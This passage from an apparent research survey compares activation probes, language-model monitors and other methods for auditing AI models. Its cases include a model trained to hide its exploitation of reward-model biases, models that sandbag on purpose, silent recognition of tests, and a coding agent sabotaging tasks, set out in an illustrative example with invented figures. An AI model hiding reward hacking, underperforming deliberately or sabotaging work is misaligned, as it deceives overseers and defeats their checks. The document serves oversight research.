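Claude's summaries are a form of supervision, because the verbaliser learns from them what a description should look like, but they contain nothing about hidden goals. The verbaliser's descriptions often include false details, so the researchers look for themes that recur across tokens.

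The audit's target was a version of Claude Haiku 3.5 trained on synthetic documents about an invented Oxford study. The study listed 52 biases of reward models, which score a model's replies during training. Further training taught the target to exploit 47 of these biases, for example by adding chocolate to recipes, and to conceal this. An agent built on Claude Sonnet 4.6 succeeded if it showed that the target had learned that its odd behaviors exploited reward-model biases.

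According to Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026), agents with an NLA and no training data won 12% to 15% of the time. Agents without one won less than 3% of the time, even with other interpretability tools. In earlier work on this kind of target, agents with sparse autoencoders succeeded only when the autoencoders' own training data included the synthetic documents.

Access to the right training data could replace the NLA. When agents could search only the pretraining data, which contained the documents, search alone worked well and the NLA added nothing. When they could also search the later training data, they did worse because they mostly searched that data instead. In that setting, the NLA helped.

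The NLA agents had some advantages over an auditor facing an unfamiliar model:

- Fraser-Taliente and colleagues trained the NLA just before the model's midpoint, where earlier research had located a feature for reward-model bias. NLAs trained two thirds of the way through did not mention reward models. This is a selection label, although the sparse autoencoders used the same layer.
- They changed the grading rules to give credit for evidence found in the model's internals. This is reasonable, but it gives NLA agents a way to win that an agent with only chat doesn't have.
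- The verbaliser started as a copy of the audited model, so its weights already contained knowledge of the Oxford study. As with other verbalisers, a correct description may therefore come from the describer rather than the activation.

Developers have the weights anyway, so the last point doesn't make the NLA less useful to them. But it suggests that scaffolded text completion is a strong black-box rival, since it also draws out what a model learned from synthetic documents. The experiment shows that NLAs beat chat and sparse autoencoders on one model, but not that they beat the best text-based tool.

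### An auditing game for underperforming models

*Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (Taylor, Black and colleagues, December 2025), from the UK AI Security Institute and its collaborators, describes a contest between two teams of people. A red team prepared five models, two of which deliberately underperformed on some tests, and a blue team had to identify those two. The blue team had the models' weights and a weaker model known to be honest, but no training data and no information about how the red team had made the models.

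| Detector | What the blue team could use | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Transcript analysis | Test transcripts from the suspect and the trusted model | Missed one underperforming model, with false alarms |
| Prompting | Repeated tests with worked examples or other system prompts | Unreliable, with false alarms |
| Deception probes | Activations, honest and dishonest instruction pairs, ordinary chats for calibration | Pointed to one underperforming model, with false alarms |
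| Fine-tuning (second phase only) | Up to 16 correct demonstrations per test from a stronger model | Identified one underperforming model, with some false alarms |

The blue team classified one of the five models correctly in the first phase, which allowed 160 hours of work, and two in the second, which allowed 80. Coin flips would get at most one of five right 19% of the time, so these scores are weak evidence of how good the methods are. The team would have done somewhat better in the first phase by relying on the probes, but it didn't trust them enough.

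Fine-tuning worked best. Training on one correct demonstration restored the full performance of both underperforming models. For the second model, the team ran out of time to try this on the relevant test and confirmed the result only afterwards. Because fine-tuning sometimes improved honest models too, it was better at removing underperformance than at detecting it.

This method used a correct answer from the test itself and changed the model's weights. It didn't read any activations, so a service that fine-tunes a model and returns only text would be enough to run it. The probes, by contrast, were trained on general instructions to be honest or dishonest. Taylor and colleagues' results therefore don't show whether activations or text are the better source when both methods use the same demonstrations.

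### Unspoken awareness of being tested

Researchers have also used NLAs to look for signs that a model recognises a test without saying so. Anthropic reports such signs on 26% of problems in a popular coding benchmark, compared with less than 1% of real user conversations. Nobody can check these figures directly, because what the model believed can't be observed.

Donnelly and colleagues tried to create a label for test recognition in November 2026. They trained Qwen3.5-27B to put the symbol § in its reply when it recognises a test, without mentioning this in its written reasoning. They then tested whether activations from before the symbol could predict it.

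| Method | How it was built | Versions tested | Best median AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Probes | Contrasting prompts, or labelled sentences from the original model's reasoning | 10 | 0.661 |
| Jacobian lens | Lists of words about testing and deployment | 22 | 0.717 |
| Activation oracle | General training in answering questions about activations | 18 | 0.632 |

The Jacobian lens estimates which words an activation makes the model more likely to produce. The medians are over four benchmarks, and no method was reliable on all four.

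To make the comparison fair, the researchers built every method on the original Qwen model, so none had learned what the symbol meant. They also chose the probes' layers using held-out labels from that model. But the table gives the version of each method that scored best on the test benchmarks, at the text position that worked best. The lens had the most versions to choose from, and its previously published version scored only 0.531.

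One of the study's controls shows how much this kind of selection matters. At the oracle's best setting, the same model without oracle training scored 0.362, so the training seemed to add 0.270. When Donnelly and colleagues instead chose the best of the same 18 settings for the model without oracle training, it scored 0.580, and the difference fell to 0.052.

The comparison didn't include a text-based detector. On one benchmark, the first word of the prompt predicts the symbol with an AUROC of 0.973, while the three methods in the table scored 0.716 to 0.850. A text classifier trained on labels from that benchmark would have beaten them. The study shows that these tools transfer poorly from the original model to the fine-tuned one, but it can't show whether activations provide information that the text doesn't.

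### An audit with matched resources

In all of these studies, the most successful method had some advantage other than access to activations:

| Study | Most successful method | What its rivals lacked | Comparison still needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| AuditBench | Scaffolded text completion | Many inputs tailored to the agent's suspicions | White-box tools with the same scaffolding |
| Introspection adapters | Adapter | About 600 models with known behaviours | A text-based tool trained on those models |
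| NLAs, no training data | NLA | A copy of the target trained to describe activations | Scaffolded text completion, and a layer chosen without prior knowledge |
| Sandbagging game | Fine-tuning | Correct demonstrations and permission to train | Probes and text classifiers given the same demonstrations |
| Awareness of tests | Jacobian lens | The largest choice of versions | A text classifier, and versions chosen on separate data |

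Zhong, Muhamed and colleagues (2026) come closest to a matched comparison in *Pando*. They trained 720 small models to make yes-or-no decisions from ten fields, such as a car's colour and price, using a hidden rule that depends on one to four of them. Every auditing agent received the same ten randomly chosen inputs with the model's decisions, and some also received the output of one white-box tool on those inputs. All the agents used the same language models and instructions to infer the rule and apply it to new cases.

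The researchers also trained one group of models to explain their decisions truthfully and another to explain them falsely, and gave a third group no training in explanations. With truthful explanations, asking the model worked at least as well as any white-box tool. In the other two groups, tools based on gradients raised accuracy by 3 to 5 percentage points. The logit lens, sparse autoencoders and a method for tracing circuits gave no reliable benefit.

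Zhong and colleagues warn of an "elicitation confounder", in which a white-box tool appears to reveal something that a better question would also have revealed. In a related result, *How to train your model organism* (2026) found that black-box audits of models with planted medical biases succeeded more often if the model mentioned the bias in its written reasoning, with a correlation of 0.79.

Even in Pando, the match isn't complete. A gradient measures how much the model's preference for "yes" would change if one field changed slightly, so ten inputs with gradients describe the effect of all ten fields at ten different points. A black-box auditor could get similar, though coarser, information by changing one field at a time, which would take about 100 more queries. Pando's agents couldn't do this because they couldn't choose their inputs. The gain of 3 to 5 points therefore measures the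 value of internals when queries are scarce, and an auditor who can query a model freely might get much of the same benefit from its text outputs.

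## A procedure for matching what each method receives

There is no agreed standard for comparing white-box and black-box detectors, but papers and competitions have proposed parts of one, and the procedure below combines them. Each control comes from the work or works named beside it. The division into three questions, the crossed table, the analysis of order, the worked example and the final checklist are this report's own synthesis, and nobody has yet tested the procedure as a whole.

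### Three questions that need different matching

| Question | What to match | What may differ | What to measure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Does the model hold information that its text lacks? | Text, labels, and the ability of the model that reads the text | Cost | What activations add to the best text-based score |
| Do internals help at a given number of labels? | Labels, text and tuning effort | Cost | W(n) − B(n) at several values of n |
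| Which monitor should a developer deploy? | Total budget, false positive rate and test cases | Labels, models and access | Recall at that false positive rate |

Researchers who want to know whether a model holds private information should give the text-based method the best reader and as many labels as they can, whatever the cost. If that method missed information that was in the text, the information would seem to be only in the activations.

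Whether internals help at a given number of labels is a narrower question. A probe can outperform a black-box method in this comparison even when the text contains all the relevant information, because the probe may need fewer examples to find the signal. A developer choosing a monitor doesn't need to know where the signal comes from.

One experiment rarely answers all three questions. In *Telling FIBS*, the probes had an advantage in labels, but the text monitors had the benefit of orders of magnitude more computing power at run time. The result is useful to a developer who already has the labels, but it doesn't answer the first two questions.

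Once researchers have picked a question, the steps are:

1. List everything that each method receives, and remove the mismatches that the question doesn't allow.
2. Test each level of access with no labels and with several numbers of labels.
3. At each number of labels, include word counts, a language model that reads the text, the target's output probabilities, and a probe on another model.
4. Give every method the same number of trials, and choose its settings by nested selection.
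5. Test the finished detectors on familiar and new kinds of cases.
6. Calculate a confidence interval for the difference between the methods, resampling related examples together.

### What to list for each method

| Resource | What to record |
|---|---|
| Training labels | Their number, the number of positives, and any instruction or pairing that served as a label |
| Selection labels | Examples that helped to choose settings, stop training or fix a sign |
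| Threshold data | The number and source of negative cases, and whether the method gives a score or only a verdict |
| Text | System prompt, written reasoning, tool results and follow-up questions |
| Reader | The model that processes the text, its size, and whether it is the target |
| Trials | Prompts, layers, probe designs and random starting points |
| Compute | Training cost, running cost, and whether someone has already computed the activations |

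Labels used only for selection can help more than labels used for training. *Can Failed Trajectories Reveal Where Agents Go Wrong?* (2026) tried both uses of the same small labelled set on the task of finding the step where an AI agent made its decisive error. The SOAP method used the labels only to choose its settings, while a logistic-regression probe trained on them. SOAP was more accurate than the probe by 3.7 to 21.7 percentage points. If a comparison listed only training labels, it would show SOAP as using no labels.

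The number of trials can also decide a close comparison. In *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini*, the researchers trained each probe from 100 random starting points and kept the one that did best on validation data. Compared with the median starting point, this lowered the test error by 0.8 percentage points on average, although the typical reduction was only 0.3. The selected probe trailed prompted Gemini 2.5 Pro by 0.43 points, so the gap might have been noticeably wider without this search. Training compute belongs on the list because, in the same study, training a probe on long prompts took 22 times as much compute as training on short ones.

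The text available to a probe depends on its position. Mendi and Bent trained probes to predict whether Qwen3 8B would decide to join a conversation. Before the model reasoned, the probe had an AUROC of 0.664 and a TF-IDF classifier on the conversation had 0.631. After the model reasoned, the probe reached 0.976, but Mendi and Bent warn that a probe at that point may recover what the model has just written. The TF-IDF classifier never saw the reasoning, so its 0.631 is not a matched baseline for the probe's 0.976.

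### Crossing access with labels

Suppose a company wants to catch a coding agent that sabotages its tasks. The company has 800 labelled transcripts and may divide each method's labels between training and selection in any proportion. The test set covers 100 new tasks, each with 4 sabotaged and 20 honest transcripts. Every method receives the same text. Each also gets 20 trials, except at zero labels, where the company cannot compare trials and uses its first attempt. The AUROCs in the table are invented.

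| Detector | 0 labels | 50 | 200 | 800 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Word counts | – | 0.62 | 0.69 | 0.76 |
| Language model, prompted or fine-tuned | 0.82 | 0.83 | 0.88 | 0.92 |
| Probe on another model | – | 0.86 | 0.89 | 0.91 |
| Agent's output probabilities | 0.74 | 0.77 | 0.79 | 0.80 |
| Agent's activations | 0.84 | 0.90 | 0.92 | 0.93 |
| Lead of activations over best black-box method | 0.02 | 0.04 | 0.03 | 0.01 |

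The last detector is a probe if labels are available and otherwise an activation oracle, which needs no training on the task. The company uses cross-validation instead of test scores to pick the best black-box method for each number of labels.

Each baseline rules out a different explanation. The low word-count scores show that vocabulary doesn't reveal the labels in this dataset. The output probabilities show that grey-box access would not be enough here. With 50 labels, a probe on the agent's activations scores 0.07 higher than the language model. A probe on another model closes 0.03 of that gap, so part of the lead comes from using a probe rather than from access to this particular agent.

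A carelessly built baseline can still make the comparison unfair after the inputs are matched. *Auditing the Judge* (2026) checks three ways a score based on the probability of "yes" could be unfairly weak: a bad rule for choosing the answer token, probabilities that a deployer could not observe, and tied scores near the maximum that a cutoff splits arbitrarily.

A study would find a clear benefit from internals if it tested only at 50 labels, but almost none if it tested only at 800. Tillman and Mossing drew learning curves of this kind for GPT-4o, and they recommend asking the model when compute is plentiful and using activations when labels are plentiful. Their most label-efficient method was a probe on the activations that follow a question such as "Does the passage contain violence?" The prompted baseline used much the same question and the same model, so the two methods received similar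 text and needed similar compute to run. They still differed in the labels they used, but training a classifier on the model's "yes" and "no" scores could have removed that difference.

Results from a small training set can vary with which examples are drawn, so each point on the curve should be the average result over several random draws of labels. All methods should receive the same draws.

### Why the order of labels and internals matters

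The split used so far adds labels first and internals second. It is equally possible to add internals first:

W(n) − B(0) = [W(0) − B(0)] + [W(n) − W(0)]

In the example, the total advantage at 50 labels is 0.90 − 0.82 = 0.08. Adding labels first gives 0.04 to labels and 0.04 to internals. Adding internals first gives 0.02 to internals and 0.06 to labels. Both calculations are correct, and they differ because labels and internals interact:

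interaction = [W(n) − B(n)] − [W(0) − B(0)]

At 50 labels the interaction is 0.04 − 0.02 = 0.02, so internals help more once some labels are available. At 800 labels it is 0.01 − 0.02 = −0.01, which suggests that labels partly replace internals.

However, the negative interaction is only a ceiling effect. AUROC (A) is harder to raise as it approaches 1, and the log-odds scale, log[A / (1 − A)], adjusts for this. On that scale, internals add 0.14 at both zero and 800 labels, so the negative interaction disappears. They add 0.38 at 50 labels, so the positive interaction remains.

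Averaging the two orders gives a single split, known in game theory as the Shapley value. At 50 labels, it assigns 0.03 to internals and 0.05 to labels. But the average is not the gain a group can expect if it already has labels and is deciding whether to seek access, or already has access and is deciding whether to buy labels. Reporting B(0), B(n), W(0) and W(n) lets each group calculate the difference it needs.

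W(0) is hard to define because an ordinary probe needs labels. The best convention is to let a team with white-box access use every black-box method too, so that W(0) is at least as high as B(0) unless the team chooses the wrong method. If no label-free use of activations beats the prompted monitor, W(0) equals B(0), and adding internals before labels attributes the whole advantage to labels. This result shows only that nobody could use the internals without labels, so they may still be useful with them.

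### New cases and the paired interval

The company also leaves one kind of sabotage, planting security holes, out of all training and selection data. On transcripts of this kind, the prompted language model scores 0.80, the fine-tuned one 0.77 and the agent's probe 0.73, which reverses the earlier ranking. Similarly, in Anthropic's lie-detection tests, prompting a larger model often beat fine-tuning on unfamiliar lies. The new cases should differ in kind from the training cases. The company should not select them by how the models behave, because testing only on cases where two models disagree can favour the self-probe.

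Next comes the uncertainty. Two detectors tested on the same transcripts tend to find the same ones difficult, so their errors partly cancel when one score is subtracted from the other:

SE² of the difference = SE_W² + SE_B² − 2r × SE_W × SE_B

Suppose each AUROC has a standard error of 0.015 and the errors have a correlation of 0.8. The standard error of the difference is then 0.0095, and the lead of 0.04 at 50 labels has a 95% interval from 0.02 to 0.06. Treating the two scores as independent would give a standard error of 0.021 and an interval that just includes zero. At 800 labels, the paired interval is from −0.01 to 0.03.

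In practice, a bootstrap gives this interval without any formula:

1. Draw 100 tasks at random from the 100 test tasks, with replacement, and keep all 24 transcripts of each task drawn.
2. Compute both detectors' AUROCs on these transcripts and subtract.
3. Repeat 2,000 times, and take the middle 95% of the differences.

Drawing whole tasks matters because transcripts of the same task resemble each other. For a simple average such as accuracy, having groups of m examples with correlation ρ within each group multiplies the variance by 1 + (m − 1)ρ. With m = 24 and ρ = 0.1, the variance is 3.3 times as large, so an interval that ignored the groups would be about 55% as wide as it should be.

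Villuri and colleagues followed this procedure on their logic problems, resampling the 30 proof structures instead of the individual conclusions. The probe led the yes-or-no margin by 0.076 on the smallest model (interval 0.057 to 0.096) and by 0.008 on the largest (interval 0.000 to 0.019). With only 30 groups, an interval that close to zero is weak evidence of any lead.

The range of results across random subsets of the data is not a confidence interval, as Kazei states. Kazei drew 30 balanced subsets for each comparison and reported the probe's lowest and highest lead. For two results on Llama 3.2 3B, the probe led in every subset, but resampling individual questions showed that both results were compatible with no lead.

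Resampling test tasks also holds the trained detectors fixed, so a claim about a training method needs several training runs. Mendi and Bent found that results varied more between repeated runs with one reinforcement-learning objective than between two different objectives, and they recommend counting runs instead of test examples when comparing objectives.

### The verdict in the example

The company finds no good evidence that its agent has information that isn't in the text. At 800 labels, adding the probe's score to the fine-tuned language model's score raises AUROC from 0.92 to 0.93. Adding the score of a probe on another model has the same effect, so the gain doesn't depend on this agent's internals.

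With 50 labels, using internals improves results on familiar sabotage by 0.02 to 0.06. With 800 labels, the company can't tell whether they help. On the new kind of sabotage, the company would do better to ignore the activations and prompt a language model.

The choice of monitor depends on prices. Suppose labeling a transcript takes $40 of an expert's time, and the agent produces 12 million transcripts a year. Prompting the large language model costs 2 cents per transcript, and running a smaller fine-tuned one costs 0.2 cents. The company sets every threshold on the same 2,000 ordinary transcripts, aiming for 1% false positives.

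| Monitor | Cost of labels | Running cost per year | Recall, familiar sabotage | Recall, new kind |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prompted language model | $0 | $240,000 | 0.41 | 0.36 |
| Fine-tuned language model | $32,000 | $24,000 | 0.60 | 0.30 |
| Probe | $32,000 | Under $100 | 0.62 | 0.20 |
| Probe, then prompted model on 5% | $32,000 | $12,000 | 0.64 | 0.28 |

With a budget of $60,000, the company should choose the cascade in the last row, which does about as well as the fine-tuned model and costs $12,000 less. That saving, rather than any hidden information the activations might reveal, is the reason to use them here.

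### Equal labels or equal cost

Some researchers hold that a comparison is meaningless unless both methods have the same labels. *A Near-Zero Monitor Readout Is Not Evidence of Behavioral Control* (2026) applies this view to its own results. Its probe scored highest among the detectors that passed its checks, but was the only one fitted to the task, so the paper calls the ranking "not comparable to the zero-shot scores".

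The strongest reason to give both methods the same labels is that labels can achieve a lot without access to internals. In *Knowing the Store* (2026), which studies what an agent can learn about its memory store, TF-IDF classifiers trained on labelled examples predicted the labels from the questions alone, with AUROCs of 0.80 to 0.97. GPT-4.1 mini, prompted with no labelled examples, could not separate the classes. If the trained classifiers had used activations, their advantage over GPT-4.1 mini would have looked like a gain from internals.

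*What Do Scan-Derived Class Prototypes Add?* (2026) reports the same check in computer vision, for a system that recognises objects with the help of 3D scans. Plain logistic regression, trained on the same labelled images without the 3D geometry, came within 0.5 percentage points of the system on one dataset and beat it on two others.

But the same number of labels doesn't always help each method equally. Adding labelled examples to GPT-4o's prompt didn't improve it in Tillman and Mossing's tests, and instruction pairs are nearly useless to a text classifier. Letting each method ignore its labels avoids some of this problem. Matching labels also doesn't account for running costs. A fine-tuned monitor as large as the agent might beat every probe and still be too expensive to use.

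The other school would let each method appear at its best for the same total cost. The Gemini researchers plot error against running cost, and McKenzie and colleagues argue that savings from probes could pay for a stronger second monitor or human review. Labels are a one-off expense, whereas a monitor costs money on every transcript. For n labels and T transcripts,

total cost = n × cost per label + training cost + T × running cost per transcript

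In the example, 800 labels cost as much as running the prompted model on 1.6 million transcripts, and the agent produces that many transcripts in less than two months. Withholding labels from the probe to try to make the comparison fair would hide the main reason to use the probe.

This approach is limited because its results depend on prices and volume. An outside auditor who checks 10,000 transcripts once would pay $200 for the prompted model and $32,000 for the labels, so the auditor should choose the prompted model, unlike the company. Prices also change quickly, so a cost comparison made today may not hold next year.

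Published cost comparisons have a more basic gap in how they allocate labels. Labels that are cheap enough for a probe are also cheap enough for a text classifier, but the Gemini study gave them only to probes. Applying the equal-cost rule consistently means offering every method the same labels at the same price.

That correction resolves much of the dispute. Showing that internals help requires equal labels, while showing that a probe is the best use of a budget requires equal total cost. A study can report both comparisons. As a precedent, Neural Processing Lab's *Rules* for a brain-decoding competition set up two parallel tracks, one of which restricts all teams to the same training data.

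### Rules that papers and competitions already use

Some existing rules focus on the target's output. Villuri and colleagues argue that every claim based on a probe should be reported with the target's yes-or-no margin, corrected for its general preference for one answer. *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models* (2026) compares a probe with the model's own confidence on the half of the questions where the model is most confident. These cases matter for safety because a check on the output would miss confident mistakes. On TruthfulQA, where 39% of the confident answers were wrong, two kinds of probe outperformed the model's confidence by a median of 0.18 and 0.30 AUROC. However, only the probes had learned from labels, so the rule doesn't separate the effect of labels from the effect of access to internals.

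Kazei's four baselines deal with the text instead. *Benchmarking Deception Probes via Black-to-White Performance Boosts* (Parrack, Attubato and Heimersheim) deals with the value of combining methods. The table compares what each rule controls.

| Rule | What it controls | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Villuri and colleagues: margin baseline | A badly placed threshold | Labels |
| *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*: confident half | Signal already in the model's confidence | Labels |
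| Kazei: strongest of four baselines | Labels and simple text cues | A language model trained on the same labels |
| Mendi and Bent: text baseline, shuffled labels, nested selection, tests within one type of case | Vocabulary, lucky layers and differences between data sources | A language model trained on the same labels |
| Parrack and colleagues: boost to a text monitor | The monitor and its text | Labels carried by the probe's scores |

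Competitions can hold more of the resources constant at once. In *Red Team*, Cadenza Labs asks how much white-box access adds "beyond black-box tools alone". The resulting contest, *Aletheia's Quest* (2026), ranks detectors by their average AUROC on hidden datasets from nine independent teams. According to EleutherAI, every detector had to process 400 conversations within 30 minutes, without internet access. These rules and the contest's separate tracks come closest to the crossed design, but they can't separate grey-box from white-box access. The size of the white-box lead also depended on the metric. EleutherAI's white-box entry beat its other entry by 0.019 in AUROC and by 0.058 in balanced accuracy.

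### Reporting checklist

- The question, and the resource list for every method.
- B(0), B(n), W(0) and W(n), with the method used for each, and learning curves between them.
- Scores for word counts, a prompted and a fine-tuned language model, output probabilities, and a probe on another model.
- The number of trials for each method, and the data used to choose settings, signs and thresholds.
- Results on familiar and new kinds of cases, as AUROC and as recall at a stated false positive rate.
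- The paired difference with its interval, the unit of resampling, and the number of training runs.
- The cost of labels, training and running, with the number of transcripts assumed.
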